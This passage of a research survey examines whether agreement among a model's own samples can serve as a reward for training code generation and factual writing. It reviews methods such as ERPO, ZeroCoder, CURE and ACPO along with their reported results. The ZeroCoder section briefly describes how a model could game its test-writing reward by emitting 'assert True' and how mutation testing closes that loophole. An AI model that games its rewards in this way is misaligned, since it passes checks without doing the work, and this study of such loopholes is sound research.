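Nogueira and colleagues provide broader evidence from 12 models and many problems. They first discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests. For each remaining pair, they compared the number of tests both programs failed with the number expected by chance. For example, if one program fails four of ten tests and the other fails five, they should have two failed tests in common on average by chance.

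On ordinary inputs, 65.9% of pairs of programs shared significantly more failures than chance predicts. On edge cases, such as the largest allowed input, 71.8% did. Some tests are harder than others, which produces overlap even if the programs contain different bugs. But Nogueira and colleagues inspected the code by hand and found that even programs with different patterns of failure often had the same underlying fault.

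Majority votes among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement they would have achieved if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, this fell to 24%. These figures may understate what a vote on outputs can do, because the calculation counts a test as failed unless more than half of the programs pass it. If two programs are correct and the other three all return different wrong outputs, the correct output would still win a vote that selects the most common output.

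The choice of models affected the overlap in failures much more than the prompt did. Asking for an unconventional solution barely changed which tests the programs failed. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the least correlated pair, while two weaker models, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, had one of the highest overlaps.

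## Does training on agreement between programs improve code generation?

Training on agreement between programs makes a model's single attempts more accurate, usually by a few percentage points. The simplest form of this training also seems to shrink the set of problems the model can solve at all, because wrong programs often agree with each other. Researchers have had better results using agreement only to reject unusual programs, and training a model to write better tests along with better programs.

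### Rewarding programs that match the majority

Launer and colleagues turned functional majority voting, which scores programs by how often their outputs match those of other programs, into a reward for TTRL. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on LiveCodeBench problems with two versions of this reward. The first selects the highest-scoring program and gives a reward of 1 to every rollout that produces the same outputs on every input. The second finds the most common output for each input separately and gives a reward of 1 only to rollouts that match all of them.

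The target can be a vector that no program produced. Suppose the correct outputs for three inputs are 5, 7 and 9, and three programs return (5, 7, 0), (5, 1, 9) and (2, 7, 9). The most common output for each input gives (5, 7, 9), which is correct, but no program matches all of it, so every reward is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. The first version would pick one of the three faulty programs and reward it.

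The two versions did about equally well. Launer and colleagues trained on a random half of the benchmark and kept the other half for testing. On the training half, mean@64 (the average correctness of 64 programs) rose from 30.8% to 36.9% with the first version and 36.6% with the second. On the test half, it rose from 31.6% to 34.3% with the first and 34.5% with the second.

The standard errors are between 3.1 and 3.8 points, so the error bars before and after training overlap, and the held-out gain is smaller than one standard error. The overlap doesn't rule out a real gain, because both models answered the same problems and much of the uncertainty probably comes from which problems are in the benchmark. A problem-by-problem comparison would remove that part of the uncertainty, but Launer and colleagues do not report one.

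### Why the ceiling fell

Launer and colleagues also trained on the full benchmark, and measured best@64, the share of problems with at least one correct program among 64.

| Training reward | Rollouts | mean@64 | Majority vote | best@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 30.8 | 41.2 | 48.9 |
| Match the winning program | 32 | 34.4 | 38.9 | 44.2 |
| Match the target vector | 32 | 36.6 | 40.5 | 46.6 |
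| Match the winning program | 128 | 36.9 | 40.5 | 45.0 |
| Match the target vector | 128 | 36.8 | 38.9 | 46.6 |

In all four runs, single programs improved and best@64 fell. The drop from 48.9% to 45.0% is only about one standard error, so it could be chance. The four runs are not independent evidence because they share the same problems and starting model.

Launer and colleagues conclude that training mostly stores the benefit of voting in the model's weights. Before training, a vote among 64 programs was 10.4 points more accurate than a single program. In the run that reached 36.9%, training reduced this difference to 3.6 points. A single program from the trained model was still less accurate than the untrained model's vote, whereas in mathematics, models trained with TTRL had exceeded the original model's vote.

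Best@64 may have fallen because the vote was sometimes wrong. Before training, the model wrote correct programs for 7.7% of the problems (48.9% minus 41.2%) where the vote chose a wrong one. Training on those problems rewards wrong programs and makes correct ones rarer, until a sample of 64 may contain none. On problems where the vote was right, training makes correct programs more common, but best@64 already counted those problems as solved. Best@64 can rise only if the model applies what it learns to problems it had never solved.

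Launer and colleagues blame this on a breakdown of the "Lucky Hit" effect, which in mathematics keeps most rewards correct even when the vote is wrong. The model's wrong programs agreed with each other too often for the effect to hold. This happened even though the setup was favourable. The vote used the benchmark's own grading inputs, so wrong programs earned rewards only when the winner or target was itself wrong.

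### Using agreement only to reject programs

In *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) have the model write ten inputs for each problem instead of using the benchmark's inputs. The training program adds the example inputs from the problem statement. A program's score is the share of all these inputs on which it returns the most common output.

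A low score predicted failure more reliably than a high score predicted success. Among Qwen3-4B's programs that scored 0.5 or less, 92% failed the benchmark's hidden tests. Among those that agreed with the majority on every input, 44% still failed, and for Qwen3-8B the figure was 52%. Part of this contrast arises because the models are weak on these problems. About 74% of all Qwen3-4B's programs failed, so programs with full agreement were correct 56% of the time, compared with about 26% overall.

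In one problem, programs must print the sum $1 + N + N^2 + \dots + N^M$, or "inf" if the sum is over a billion. All 16 programs agreed on all ten generated inputs, but two of them were wrong. For $N = 2$ and $M = 29$, the sum is 1,073,741,823, and those two programs printed it instead of "inf". The generated inputs included $M = 20$ and $M = 30$, but not the case that exposes the error.

ERPO, the method that Xu and colleagues propose, therefore uses agreement mainly to identify programs to reject. It calculates GRPO advantages from the scores, discards the advantages of the top-scoring half of the programs, and keeps the rest, which are usually negative. Training then makes programs with low agreement less likely without directly reinforcing those with high agreement.

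This limits the damage from a wrong majority but doesn't prevent it. In the earlier example, three of five programs wrongly return 0 for an empty list. Ordinary GRPO would give each wrong program an advantage of +0.82 and each of the two correct programs −1.22. ERPO removes the +0.82 but keeps the −1.22, so it still penalizes the correct programs.

Penalties alone can also make a model's choices increasingly random. ERPO counters this with a second penalty that applies when the model's entropy exceeds a fixed limit. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. The table shows results on LiveCodeBench. The public tests in the last row are examples with correct outputs, but a program can pass them and still fail the hidden tests.

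| Training method | Qwen3-4B pass@1 | Qwen3-4B best@16 | Qwen3-8B pass@1 | Qwen3-8B best@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 34.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |
| GRPO on agreement scores | 27.8 | 30.9 | 26.3 | 29.1 |
| Penalties for scores below 0.5 | 25.7 | 39.4 | 25.9 | 39.4 |
| ERPO | 36.7 | 46.3 | 35.1 | 50.9 |
| GRPO on public tests | 33.8 | 35.4 | 32.1 | 37.1 |

Rewarding agreement directly produced a small gain in pass@1 and a loss in best@16, as Launer and colleagues had also found, but ERPO raised both. Over three runs with Qwen3-4B, ERPO's pass@1 averaged 36.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Even with 256 attempts per problem, the share of problems solved at least once rose from 40.1% to 51.9%, so training on agreement does not always reduce the share of problems a model can solve in many attempts. ERPO also raised Qwen3-4B's average pass@1 on three other contest benchmarks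 from 13.8% to 25.4%.

ERPO outperformed training on the public tests, but the two runs used different update rules, so the result does not show that agreement is a better way to judge programs than true outputs. Xu and colleagues did not try ERPO's rule with the test results. They also report no run that penalized a random half of the programs, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from agreement and how much from the update rule.

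### Comparing agreement with random selection

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *UCoder*, did compare agreement with random selection, but in supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. Their model writes its own programming problems, with about 100 tests and 128 candidate programs for each. UCoder groups the programs that pass the same tests and takes the largest group. Within that group, it prefers programs that run without errors, then those with the lowest perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under the model. The model trains on the chosen programs, and the cycle repeats for up to six rounds.

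The smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, gained the most. After six rounds, its score had risen from 13.0% to 22.9% on LiveCodeBench and from 72.0% to 85.2% on MBPP, a set of short Python problems. By the round that Wu and colleagues judged best, the 32-billion-parameter model's score had risen from 86.2% to 89.7% on MBPP but fallen from 22.1% to 21.4% on LiveCodeBench. The round-by-round results may not be fully reliable, because the smallest model has identical scores in rounds two and four on all ten measures, which looks like a copying error.

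To test the selection rule, Wu and colleagues trained the same models on programs chosen in other ways. Averaging their ten benchmark scores gives this comparison:

| How the training programs were chosen | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from programs that ran successfully | 41.6 | 49.0 | 51.6 |
| From the largest groups with matching outputs | 41.9 | 48.9 | 51.4 |
| By lowest perplexity | 44.0 | 50.2 | 52.6 |
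| UCoder's full rule | 44.2 | 50.9 | 54.4 |

Choosing by matching outputs alone was no better than choosing at random. The full rule beat random choice by 1.9 to 2.8 points, but for the smallest model, choosing by low perplexity alone did nearly as well. Agreement may therefore help as one filter among several.

### How ZeroCoder trains programs and tests together

ZeroCoder, by Fan and colleagues, changes what the programs have to agree with. One model writes both programs and tests, using a different prompt for each role, and learns from the results of running them against each other. For each problem, training works as follows:

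1. The model writes eight programs and eight tests.
2. ZeroCoder runs every program on every test and records the results in a matrix, with a 1 for each pass and a 0 for each failure.
3. A selection rule uses the matrix to choose a consensus group of programs that are probably correct. Fan and colleagues tried CodeT, MaxPass and two settings of $\mathcal{B}^4$.
4. In its role as programmer, the model earns a reward of 1 for each program in the group and 0 for each of the others.
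5. In its role as tester, the model earns a reward for each test, based on one program drawn at random from the group.

The two roles take turns, so each update trains only one of them. Before training, ZeroCoder also discards problems whose matrix has a rank below 2. Rank is the number of linearly independent rows. If every program passes every test, all the rows are the same and the rank is 1, so the matrix can't be used to tell the programs apart.

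The tests need a carefully designed reward because the model could otherwise game it. If a test earned its reward just for accepting the chosen program, the model could write `assert True`, which every program passes. Such tests would be perfectly consistent with the consensus and useless for finding errors. ZeroCoder prevents this with a method from software engineering called mutation testing. It makes small changes to the chosen program, such as replacing `<` with `<=`, and checks how many of these altered programs, or mutants, the test rejects. The test's reward is

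$$r = r_{\text{pass}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{mut}} + r_{\text{format}}.$$

Here $r_{\text{pass}}$ is 1 if the chosen program passes the test, $r_{\text{mut}}$ is the share of mutants that fail it, and $r_{\text{format}}$ is −1 if the test can't run and 0 otherwise. The weight $\lambda$ rises from 1 to 1.5 during training, so the model first learns to write valid tests and then demanding ones. At $\lambda = 1$, `assert True` receives a reward of 1, while a test that the chosen program passes and six of ten mutants fail receives 1.6.

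The formula as written has another loophole, because a test that every program fails would reject all the mutants and earn at least 1. Fan and colleagues' evaluation seems to exclude such tests from the mutation score, since 82.5% of the smallest untrained model's tests on LiveCodeBench were wrong, yet its tests caught only 3% of mutants on average. If the training code also excludes them, this loophole doesn't exist in practice.

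### How much ZeroCoder improved

Fan and colleagues trained three models on problems from APPS, a large collection of programming exercises. The table shows the average of six programming scores, including one for each of three APPS difficulty levels. In the two comparison methods, the model was trained only to write programs, and a program had to pass every test to earn a reward. One method used a fixed set of tests, and the other generated new tests during training.

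| Model | Before training | Fixed tests | New tests, no tester training | ZeroCoder (range over selection rules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 18.0 | 17.1 | 16.6 | 18.8–20.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 30.4 | 29.6 | 30.3 | 33.5–34.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 34.7 | 31.1 | 32.9 | 35.1–39.8 |

The largest gain, from one setting of $\mathcal{B}^4$, was 5 percentage points, from 34.7% to 39.8%, or 14.5% of the starting score. The other three rules reached 35.1%, 36.3% and 36.3%, and one of those was $\mathcal{B}^4$ with a single prior assumption changed. Nobody could have known which rule to use without labels, so the average of all four rules, 36.9%, is a fairer estimate of what to expect. Some component scores are also based on few problems. The 10-point gain on the easiest APPS level, for example, is six problems out of 60.

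Both comparison methods made all three models worse. Fan and colleagues suggest that this happened because a weak tester falls behind as the programmer improves. The strict reward may be another cause, because a single wrong test rejects every correct program. Before training, 84% of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct's tests on LiveCodeBench were right. If errors were independent, a set of eight such tests would be entirely right only about a quarter of the time. ZeroCoder's selection rules can tolerate a few wrong tests, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of training the tester. An experiment that used the same selection rules with an untrained tester would isolate that benefit.

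Removing the mutation reward gives clearer evidence that good tests matter. In a version of ZeroCoder trained with a few labelled problems, this lowered the largest model's average from 42.2% to 35.3%, barely above its starting point. The smaller models lost 1.9 and 2.5 points.

### Selector drift

A fixed selection rule can become less accurate during training, because each rule works best at a certain level of reliability in the programs and tests, and training changes that level. Fan and colleagues call this selector drift. They checked the selected programs for 300 training problems against the official tests and found that, with fixed rules, the share of selected programs that were wrong fluctuated and sometimes rose.

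Their remedy, Dy$\mathcal{B}^4$, uses ten labelled problems. Before each training step, it tries 80 settings of $\mathcal{B}^4$ on these problems and keeps the one that most often selects a correct program. Ten problems allow only 11 different scores, so many settings must tie, but using 50 or 100 problems gave similar results. This recalibration takes 2% of the training time, while running the programs on the tests and checking the mutants takes 83%.

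With Dy$\mathcal{B}^4$, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct averaged 42.2%, close to the 43.2% it reached with true solutions and tests for all the training problems. To test whether the benefit came from recalibration or simply from having the labels, Fan and colleagues added the same ten problems to the fixed-rule runs as ordinary labelled training data. Those runs reached only 35.0% to 37.4%. Dy$\mathcal{B}^4$ also did best on the two smaller models, by 1.4 and 2.0 points.

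The setting of $\mathcal{B}^4$ that scored 39.8% without any labels scored 37.1% with ten labelled problems added. Extra correct labels should not lower the score, so differences of two or three points between these single runs may be due to chance. The 4.8-point advantage of Dy$\mathcal{B}^4$ on the largest model is harder to attribute to chance.

### True tests and execution as the judge

ZeroCoder resembles an earlier method, CURE, which Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) described in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*. CURE also trains one model to write programs and tests, but it uses true tests instead of consensus. It needs no reference solutions, but every training problem comes with true tests, and a program's reward is the number it passes.

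The true tests also show which programs are correct, and CURE uses this to reward the tests that the model writes. If a test accepts all the correct programs, its reward is the number of wrong programs it rejects. If it rejects any correct program, it loses a point for every wrong program it accepts. For example, if six of 16 programs are correct, a test that accepts all six and rejects seven of the ten wrong ones earns 7. Both `assert True` and a test that no program can pass earn 0.

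Wang and colleagues derived this reward from a condition for when model-written tests can be trusted. Let $q$ be the share of tests that are correct, $a$ the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and $b$ the chance that it passes a wrong one. Assume that correct programs pass every correct test and fail every wrong one. Given enough tests, a correct program will then pass more of them than a wrong program if and only if

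$$\mu = q(1-a) - (1-q)b > 0.$$

More tests help if $\mu$ is positive and do harm if it is negative, which resembles Condorcet's theorem. With $q = 0.7$, $a = 0.4$ and $b = 0.1$, $\mu$ is 0.39. With $q = 0.4$ and $a = b = 0.5$, it is −0.1, and a large set of tests will favour the wrong program. $b$ is likely to be high when a problem has only two possible outputs, because a wrong program's output then matches a wrong test's expected output.

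CURE raised the accuracy of single programs by an average of 5.3 points and the accuracy of tests by 37.8 points, for models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues then used a smaller model trained with CURE to write tests for training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which improved about as much with these tests as with true ones. This second run needed no labels, but the model that wrote its tests had learned from labelled problems. The result suggests using labels to train a good tester, then reusing it on problems that have no labels.

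*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model without labels or agreement. The model invents a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The model then has to predict the output from the program and input, find an input that makes the program produce a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. Python checks every answer, so a wrong answer isn't rewarded even if all the model's attempts agree on it. The average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder on three programming benchmarks rose from 56.6% to 61.6%, although most of the gain came from LiveCodeBench.

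Running a Python program shows what it returns, but not what someone wanted it to return. *Absolute Zero* avoids this problem by making up tasks in which the program defines the right answer. When the task is a written request with no tests, agreement between programs is one way to estimate the expected output. This makes more problems available for training, but the rewards are less reliable.

### Agreement as a source of test data

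Agreement can also supply expected outputs before training begins. *rStar-Coder* (2025) uses it to label invented contest problems that have no reference solution. If most candidate programs return identical outputs on the whole set of inputs, both the outputs and the programs that produced them count as correct.

*X-Coder* (2026) measures how often such labels are wrong. For 500 problems with known answers, the reasoning model R1-0528 wrote several solutions, and a vote among them decided the output for each of 20 inputs. With eight solutions per problem, 5.27% of the outputs were wrong. This rate could still leave many test suites with at least one error. If errors were independent, only about a third of 20-test suites would have none, though errors in different tests for the same problem probably occur together, which would raise that share.

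### Different models and whole repositories

No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of training on agreement between programs from different models. Liu found that such agreement was a useful sign of correctness on HumanEval+, but used it only to choose programs, not to train models. Co-RL's main programming scores came from training on mathematics. The idea is worth testing because using different models might prevent some of the wrong majorities that lowered the ceiling in single-model training, though bugs shared across models would limit the benefit.

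Training on program agreement also appears not to have been tried on whole software repositories. The experiments described here mostly use contest problems or short functions, and Xu and colleagues leave larger projects to future work because running them takes much more infrastructure. In a repository, a model usually has to fix a reported issue by writing a patch, a set of changes to existing files. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) lists the rewards researchers use for this: test results, similarity to a known fix, and scores from a trained judge.

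R4P, a judge from *Scalable Supervision for Software Agents via Patch Reasoning* (2025), is the closest method to voting. It is meant for software issues with few or no tests. It reads a group of patches for the same issue and uses each one as evidence about the others, but it evaluates them by reasoning and doesn't reward a patch for matching the majority.

Agreement would also be harder to define for patches, because two good fixes may behave differently wherever the issue report leaves something open, such as the wording of an error message. True tests already have this problem, according to *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026). If hidden tests reject some reasonable patches because of details the task never specified, training favours the patches that happen to match those details. If the tests accept a wrong patch, training rewards the mistake. A vote among patches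 could make both kinds of error, with no reference fix to correct them.

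## Can agreement supervise factual claims?

Agreement can make a model's factual writing more accurate, mainly by training the model to leave out claims that its own samples disagree on. But agreement is much weaker evidence that a claim is true, because a model can repeat the same misconception or outdated fact in every sample. Retrieved documents can expose such errors, but training with them is also difficult. When researchers reran five factuality training methods in 2026, all of which relied on retrieved evidence or answer keys, they found almost no gain over the model without this training.

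### Making free text comparable

Two accurate biographies of the same person may not have a single sentence in common, so a program can't hold a vote among whole texts. It has to break them into pieces small enough to compare. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, did this in five steps:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the text into single claims, such as "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello".
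2. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?"
3. A language model answers the question 20 times.
4. A program groups the answers that mean the same thing.
5. The claim's score is the share of answers in the largest group.

An ambiguous question can lower the agreement score even when the model knows the answer. If the question were "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?", half of the answers might be "cello" and the other half "basketball", even if the model always names the right instrument when asked which one he plays.

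Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that simply regenerating each sentence would not work. One sample might describe a person's family and another their profession, so the samples would differ without disagreeing about any fact.

To group answers by meaning, Farquhar and colleagues ask a language model whether each answer implies the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" imply each other as answers to a question about the capital of France, so they go in the same group. This test can be too strict. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some samples gave 1 October 1998 and others just 1998. The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the program treated these answers as disagreeing, though most readers would ignore the difference.

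Instead of the size of the largest group, Farquhar and colleagues measure semantic entropy, which is how evenly the answers are spread over all the groups. In its simplest version, where $P(c)$ is the share of answers in group $c$, it is

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_c P(c)\,\ln P(c).$$

If ten answers all mean the same thing, the semantic entropy is 0. If eight share one meaning and the other two each have their own, it is 0.64. If all ten differ in meaning, it is 2.30.

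Farquhar and colleagues used this score to detect errors, not to train a model. Across 30 combinations of model and task, a randomly chosen correct answer had lower semantic entropy than a randomly chosen wrong one 79% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 69% for entropy calculated over exact wordings and 70% for asking the model whether its answer was true. The method also detected errors better than asking the model directly about each claim when tested on 150 claims from biographies written by GPT-4.

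Farquhar and colleagues designed their method for what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. For example, when asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes named the correct variant of a protein and sometimes a different variant. They state that the method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong.

### Training on claim-level agreement

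Tian and colleagues had already used a similar score to train models. They sampled several responses to each prompt, averaged the scores of the claims in each response, and treated the response with the higher average in each pair as the better one. They then trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred responses more probable relative to rejected ones. For comparison, they trained other models on pairs ranked by the share of claims that Wikipedia supported.

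The prompts were requests for biographies of well-known people and questions about common medical conditions. The table shows the average number of correct and wrong claims per response, with the average share of correct claims in brackets.

| Model and topic | Before preference training | Trained on agreement | Trained on Wikipedia checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1-7B, biographies | 13.8 / 12.2 (56.8%) | 10.6 / 2.9 (78.3%) | 14.8 / 3.8 (81.2%) |
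| Llama-1-7B, medical | 10.8 / 6.3 (63.0%) | 12.3 / 6.9 (64.2%) | 10.9 / 4.5 (70.7%) |
| Llama-2-7B, biographies | 12.2 / 5.2 (70.1%) | 11.3 / 2.1 (84.6%) | 17.1 / 2.0 (89.5%) |
| Llama-2-7B, medical | 11.8 / 6.8 (63.5%) | 11.4 / 4.8 (70.4%) | 12.5 / 3.5 (78.3%) |

Training on agreement removed three quarters of the wrong claims from Llama-1's biographies, but also almost a quarter of the correct ones. Its medical answers hardly improved. Training on Wikipedia checks gave a higher share of correct claims in all four cases and never reduced the number of correct claims. This comparison favours Wikipedia somewhat, because the evaluation used the same kind of Wikipedia check as the training. Human raters confirmed a large improvement for the Wikipedia-trained Llama-1 but did not rate the model trained on agreement.

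The exact size of these effects is also uncertain. The first version of Tian et al. (2024) reports that training on Wikipedia checks cut the error rate by 58% for biographies and 40% for medical answers, compared with Llama-2's standard chat version. The conference version gives 53% and 50%.

Tian and colleagues trained a more accurate model by matching words than by using GPT-3.5, a better judge of meaning. When they grouped answers that contained the same words, ignoring common ones such as "the", 84.0% of the claims in the trained model's biographies were correct, compared with 79.4% when GPT-3.5 decided which answers were equivalent.

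The score also has a flaw: it ignores what the claim says, as Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues (2025) point out in *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering*. Suppose a biography gives Yo-Yo Ma's birth year as 1951, and 18 of the 20 new answers give 1955, which is correct. The claim scores 0.9 because those 18 agree with each other, even though they contradict it. The score therefore rewards a response for covering topics on which the model has a settled answer, whether or not the response gives that answer.

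### Rewarding claims that recur

Chen and colleagues' method, ACPO, avoids this flaw by comparing the claims themselves. It samples 30 responses to a question and treats every sentence as one claim. A small model converts the sentences to vectors, and a clustering program groups the similar ones. Each sentence in a group of two or more adds a point to its response's score, and each isolated sentence subtracts one. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses form a pair for DPO.

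A threshold of two is very low. If a model makes a particular false claim in a tenth of its responses, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of the other 29 responses will match a response that contains it. ACPO therefore mostly penalizes one-off inventions, and a false claim that recurs even occasionally earns a point. Sentence vectors may also group "born in 1951" with "born in 1955", because the wording is nearly identical.

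Chen and colleagues trained two models and compared ACPO with FactAlign, which uses labels based on retrieved evidence. The table shows the percentage of correct claims, with the average number of claims per response in brackets. LongFact has questions on many topics, and BioGen has requests for biographies.

| Model and benchmark | Before training | FactAlign | ACPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, LongFact | 79.8 (121) | 83.3 (120) | 82.1 (144) |
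| Llama-3-8B, BioGen | 55.9 (61) | 57.1 (57) | 58.0 (68) |
| Phi-3-mini, LongFact | 78.0 (90) | 81.2 (114) | 84.6 (71) |
| Phi-3-mini, BioGen | 41.7 (88) | 47.1 (101) | 51.8 (67) |

ACPO did better than FactAlign in three of the four cases, without using outside evidence. But the two models improved in different ways. Phi-3-mini made about a quarter fewer claims, and multiplying the averages suggests that it dropped many wrong ones but also some correct ones. Llama-3-8B wrote more, and its number of wrong claims stayed about the same or rose slightly. Chen and colleagues attribute Phi-3-mini's shorter responses to its less consistent samples. A short response loses fewer points when many sentences are isolated.

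Beating FactAlign may be weak evidence that a method improves factuality. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with FactAlign and four other methods, and tested all five the same way. With FactAlign, 34.3% of the model's claims were supported on biographies and 59.8% on general factual questions, slightly below the untrained model's 35.1% and 61.8%. None of the five methods substantially improved results on any benchmark. They ran each method only once, with less training than some of the original papers used, so larger runs might do better. They did not test ACPO or the agreement-based training of Tian and colleagues, and nobody appears to have reproduced either independently.

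### Is retrieved evidence a better reward?

Retrieval supplies information from outside the model, which voting does not. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) applies online reinforcement learning to long answers and checks each claim against retrieved documents. Amatya and colleagues call this method FactGRPO and give the main part of its reward as $S/(1+T)$, where $T$ is the number of claims in a response and $S$ is the number that the evidence supports. A response with 8 supported claims out of 10 scores 0.73, and one with 40 out of 50 scores 0.78, although both are 80% accurate.

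FactGRPO's full reward also includes a relevance rating, but this had little influence in the reproduction. A true but irrelevant claim earned as much reward as a useful one, and 36% of the trained model's biographies contained irrelevant claims. FAITH, another of the five methods, failed in the opposite way, producing one-sentence biographies with an average of 0.4 supported claims. These had the highest accuracy of any method because they made so few claims.

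*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses a simpler reward that depends only on whether a response contradicts the retrieved documents. This removes the incentive to add irrelevant facts, but a response that says very little is also unlikely to contradict anything. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) checks facts before training instead. It lists facts that the base model can state correctly, then rewards responses for covering them, with no retrieval during training.

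Retrieval is also an imperfect verifier. Amatya and colleagues labelled 300 claims by hand to test VeriScore, a program that checks claims against web search results. On claims where the two labellers agreed, their verdict matched 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. VeriScore rejects a claim when it finds no supporting evidence, even if the search missed the right page. Checking the biographies against Wikipedia instead of web results lowered their measured accuracy by about 20 points, a larger change than most of the training methods produced.

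### How errors behave for different kinds of fact

Agreement is most reliable on well-documented facts, but it is also least useful for training on them. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model which European country has fado as its national music, every sample answered Portugal. If agreement were the reward, all the samples would score the same, and GRPO would have no differences in reward to train on.

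Even when a model answers a question correctly every time, misleading context can change its answer. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) selected 995 questions that a model had answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they added misleading context, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 33.8%. Agreement among repeated samples shows only that an answer is stable under the same prompt. This is also a reason for models to answer separately before a vote, since a model that sees a wrong majority may adopt its answer.

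On rare facts, disagreement is more informative than agreement. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model about the function of a little-known protein, STARD10, and got a different function in every sample. This scatter is a good sign that the model doesn't have the answer, but it depends on the question having many plausible answers. A model that has to guess an obscure French painter's birthplace may answer Paris in every sample.

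When a popular misconception exists, agreement can indicate an error, because a false belief that is common in the training data can appear in every sample. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied answers that were wrong in the same way in all 16 attempts. On science and trivia questions, larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many consistent errors or slightly more. Semantic entropy could not separate the consistent errors from correct answers, which is almost true by definition, because identical answers have an entropy of zero. The paper did not establish what caused the errors, so some may not come from popular misconceptions.

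A second model can expose some of these errors. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B was consistently wrong, Llama-3.1-70B consistently gave the same wrong answer on only 9.6%. This figure is not directly comparable with the 60% overlap that Kim and colleagues found between models on multiple-choice questions, because they counted only questions that both models got wrong, while the 9.6% is a share of all Qwen's consistent errors, including those on questions that the larger Llama model answered correctly. Free-text answers can also be wrong in more ways than multiple-choice answers, so two models are less likely to make the same error.

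If a fact changes after a model's training data ends, for example because a law is amended, the model's samples will agree on the old answer, and so will other models trained on data from the same period. A newer model might give the right answer and be outvoted. Xu and colleagues left changing facts out of their experiments, so their results don't apply here. Retrieval is the obvious remedy, provided the documents are current.

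When an answer depends on a convention, agreement may only show that the models follow the same one. For example, legal doctrines differ on when the law begins to protect a life. Conversely, two models can disagree because one gives a date and the other a year, or because they use different units, as with some of the unanimous "errors" on GPQA. Such questions need to specify the convention before a vote can provide evidence about the fact.

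### The case against polling

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, make the broadest case against using agreement for factual questions. They asked five open models yes/no or true/false questions, drawing 25 samples per question at each of two temperatures (a setting that controls how random the sampling is). They combined the answers with five voting rules:

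- **Majority vote.** Choose the most common answer.
- **Highest confidence.** Choose the answer from the sample that reports the highest confidence.
- **Confidence-weighted vote.** Give more weight to samples that report higher confidence.
- **Prediction-weighted vote.** Give more weight to answers that the model expects to be popular.
- **Surprisingly popular.** Choose the answer that gets more votes than the models predicted.

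The last rule is meant to find the correct answer when only a well-informed minority knows it. Suppose 80% of people wrongly answer "yes" when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and on average people predict that 92% will. "No" gets 20% of the votes, more than the 8% people expected, so the rule correctly picks "no".

The table shows the average accuracy of single samples and the accuracy of a majority vote, both at the higher temperature. BoolQ tests factual knowledge, Com2Sense tests common sense, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has very hard expert questions. The results cover 100 questions each from BoolQ and Com2Sense, but only 35 from HLE.

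| Model | BoolQ | Com2Sense | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.1 → 61.0 | – | 27.3 → 28.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 74.0 → 79.9 | 62.5 → 38.9 | 10.1 → 11.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.1 → 80.0 | 65.0 → 41.2 | 11.7 → 8.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.8 → 77.0 | 51.7 → 28.3 | 28.2 → 25.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.9 → 69.9 | 75.6 → 77.1 | 21.4 → 20.2 |

No rule consistently beat a single sample. On BoolQ, the surprisingly popular rule scored within about two points of the majority vote for every model. Pooling all five models didn't help on HLE either, where accuracy was 5.7% (two of 35 questions). Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that polling cannot replace a verifier because the models' errors are too correlated. They support this with tests on forecasting and on random strings with no correct answer.

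The large losses on Com2Sense call for caution because they are hard to reconcile with another figure in the same paper. gpt-oss-20b's majority vote scored 38.9%, while its single samples averaged 62.5%. This is possible only if the correct answer received at least 39% of the votes, on average, on the questions where it lost. Votes that close should often change when the model is sampled again. But across the four models tested on Com2Sense, the majority answer changed between the two temperatures in only 1.5% of cases. A scoring or parsing error may explain the discrepancy.

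The BoolQ results are more plausible and show no harm from voting. The majority answer rarely changed here either, which suggests that a model usually gave the same answer every time, so voting could not change it.

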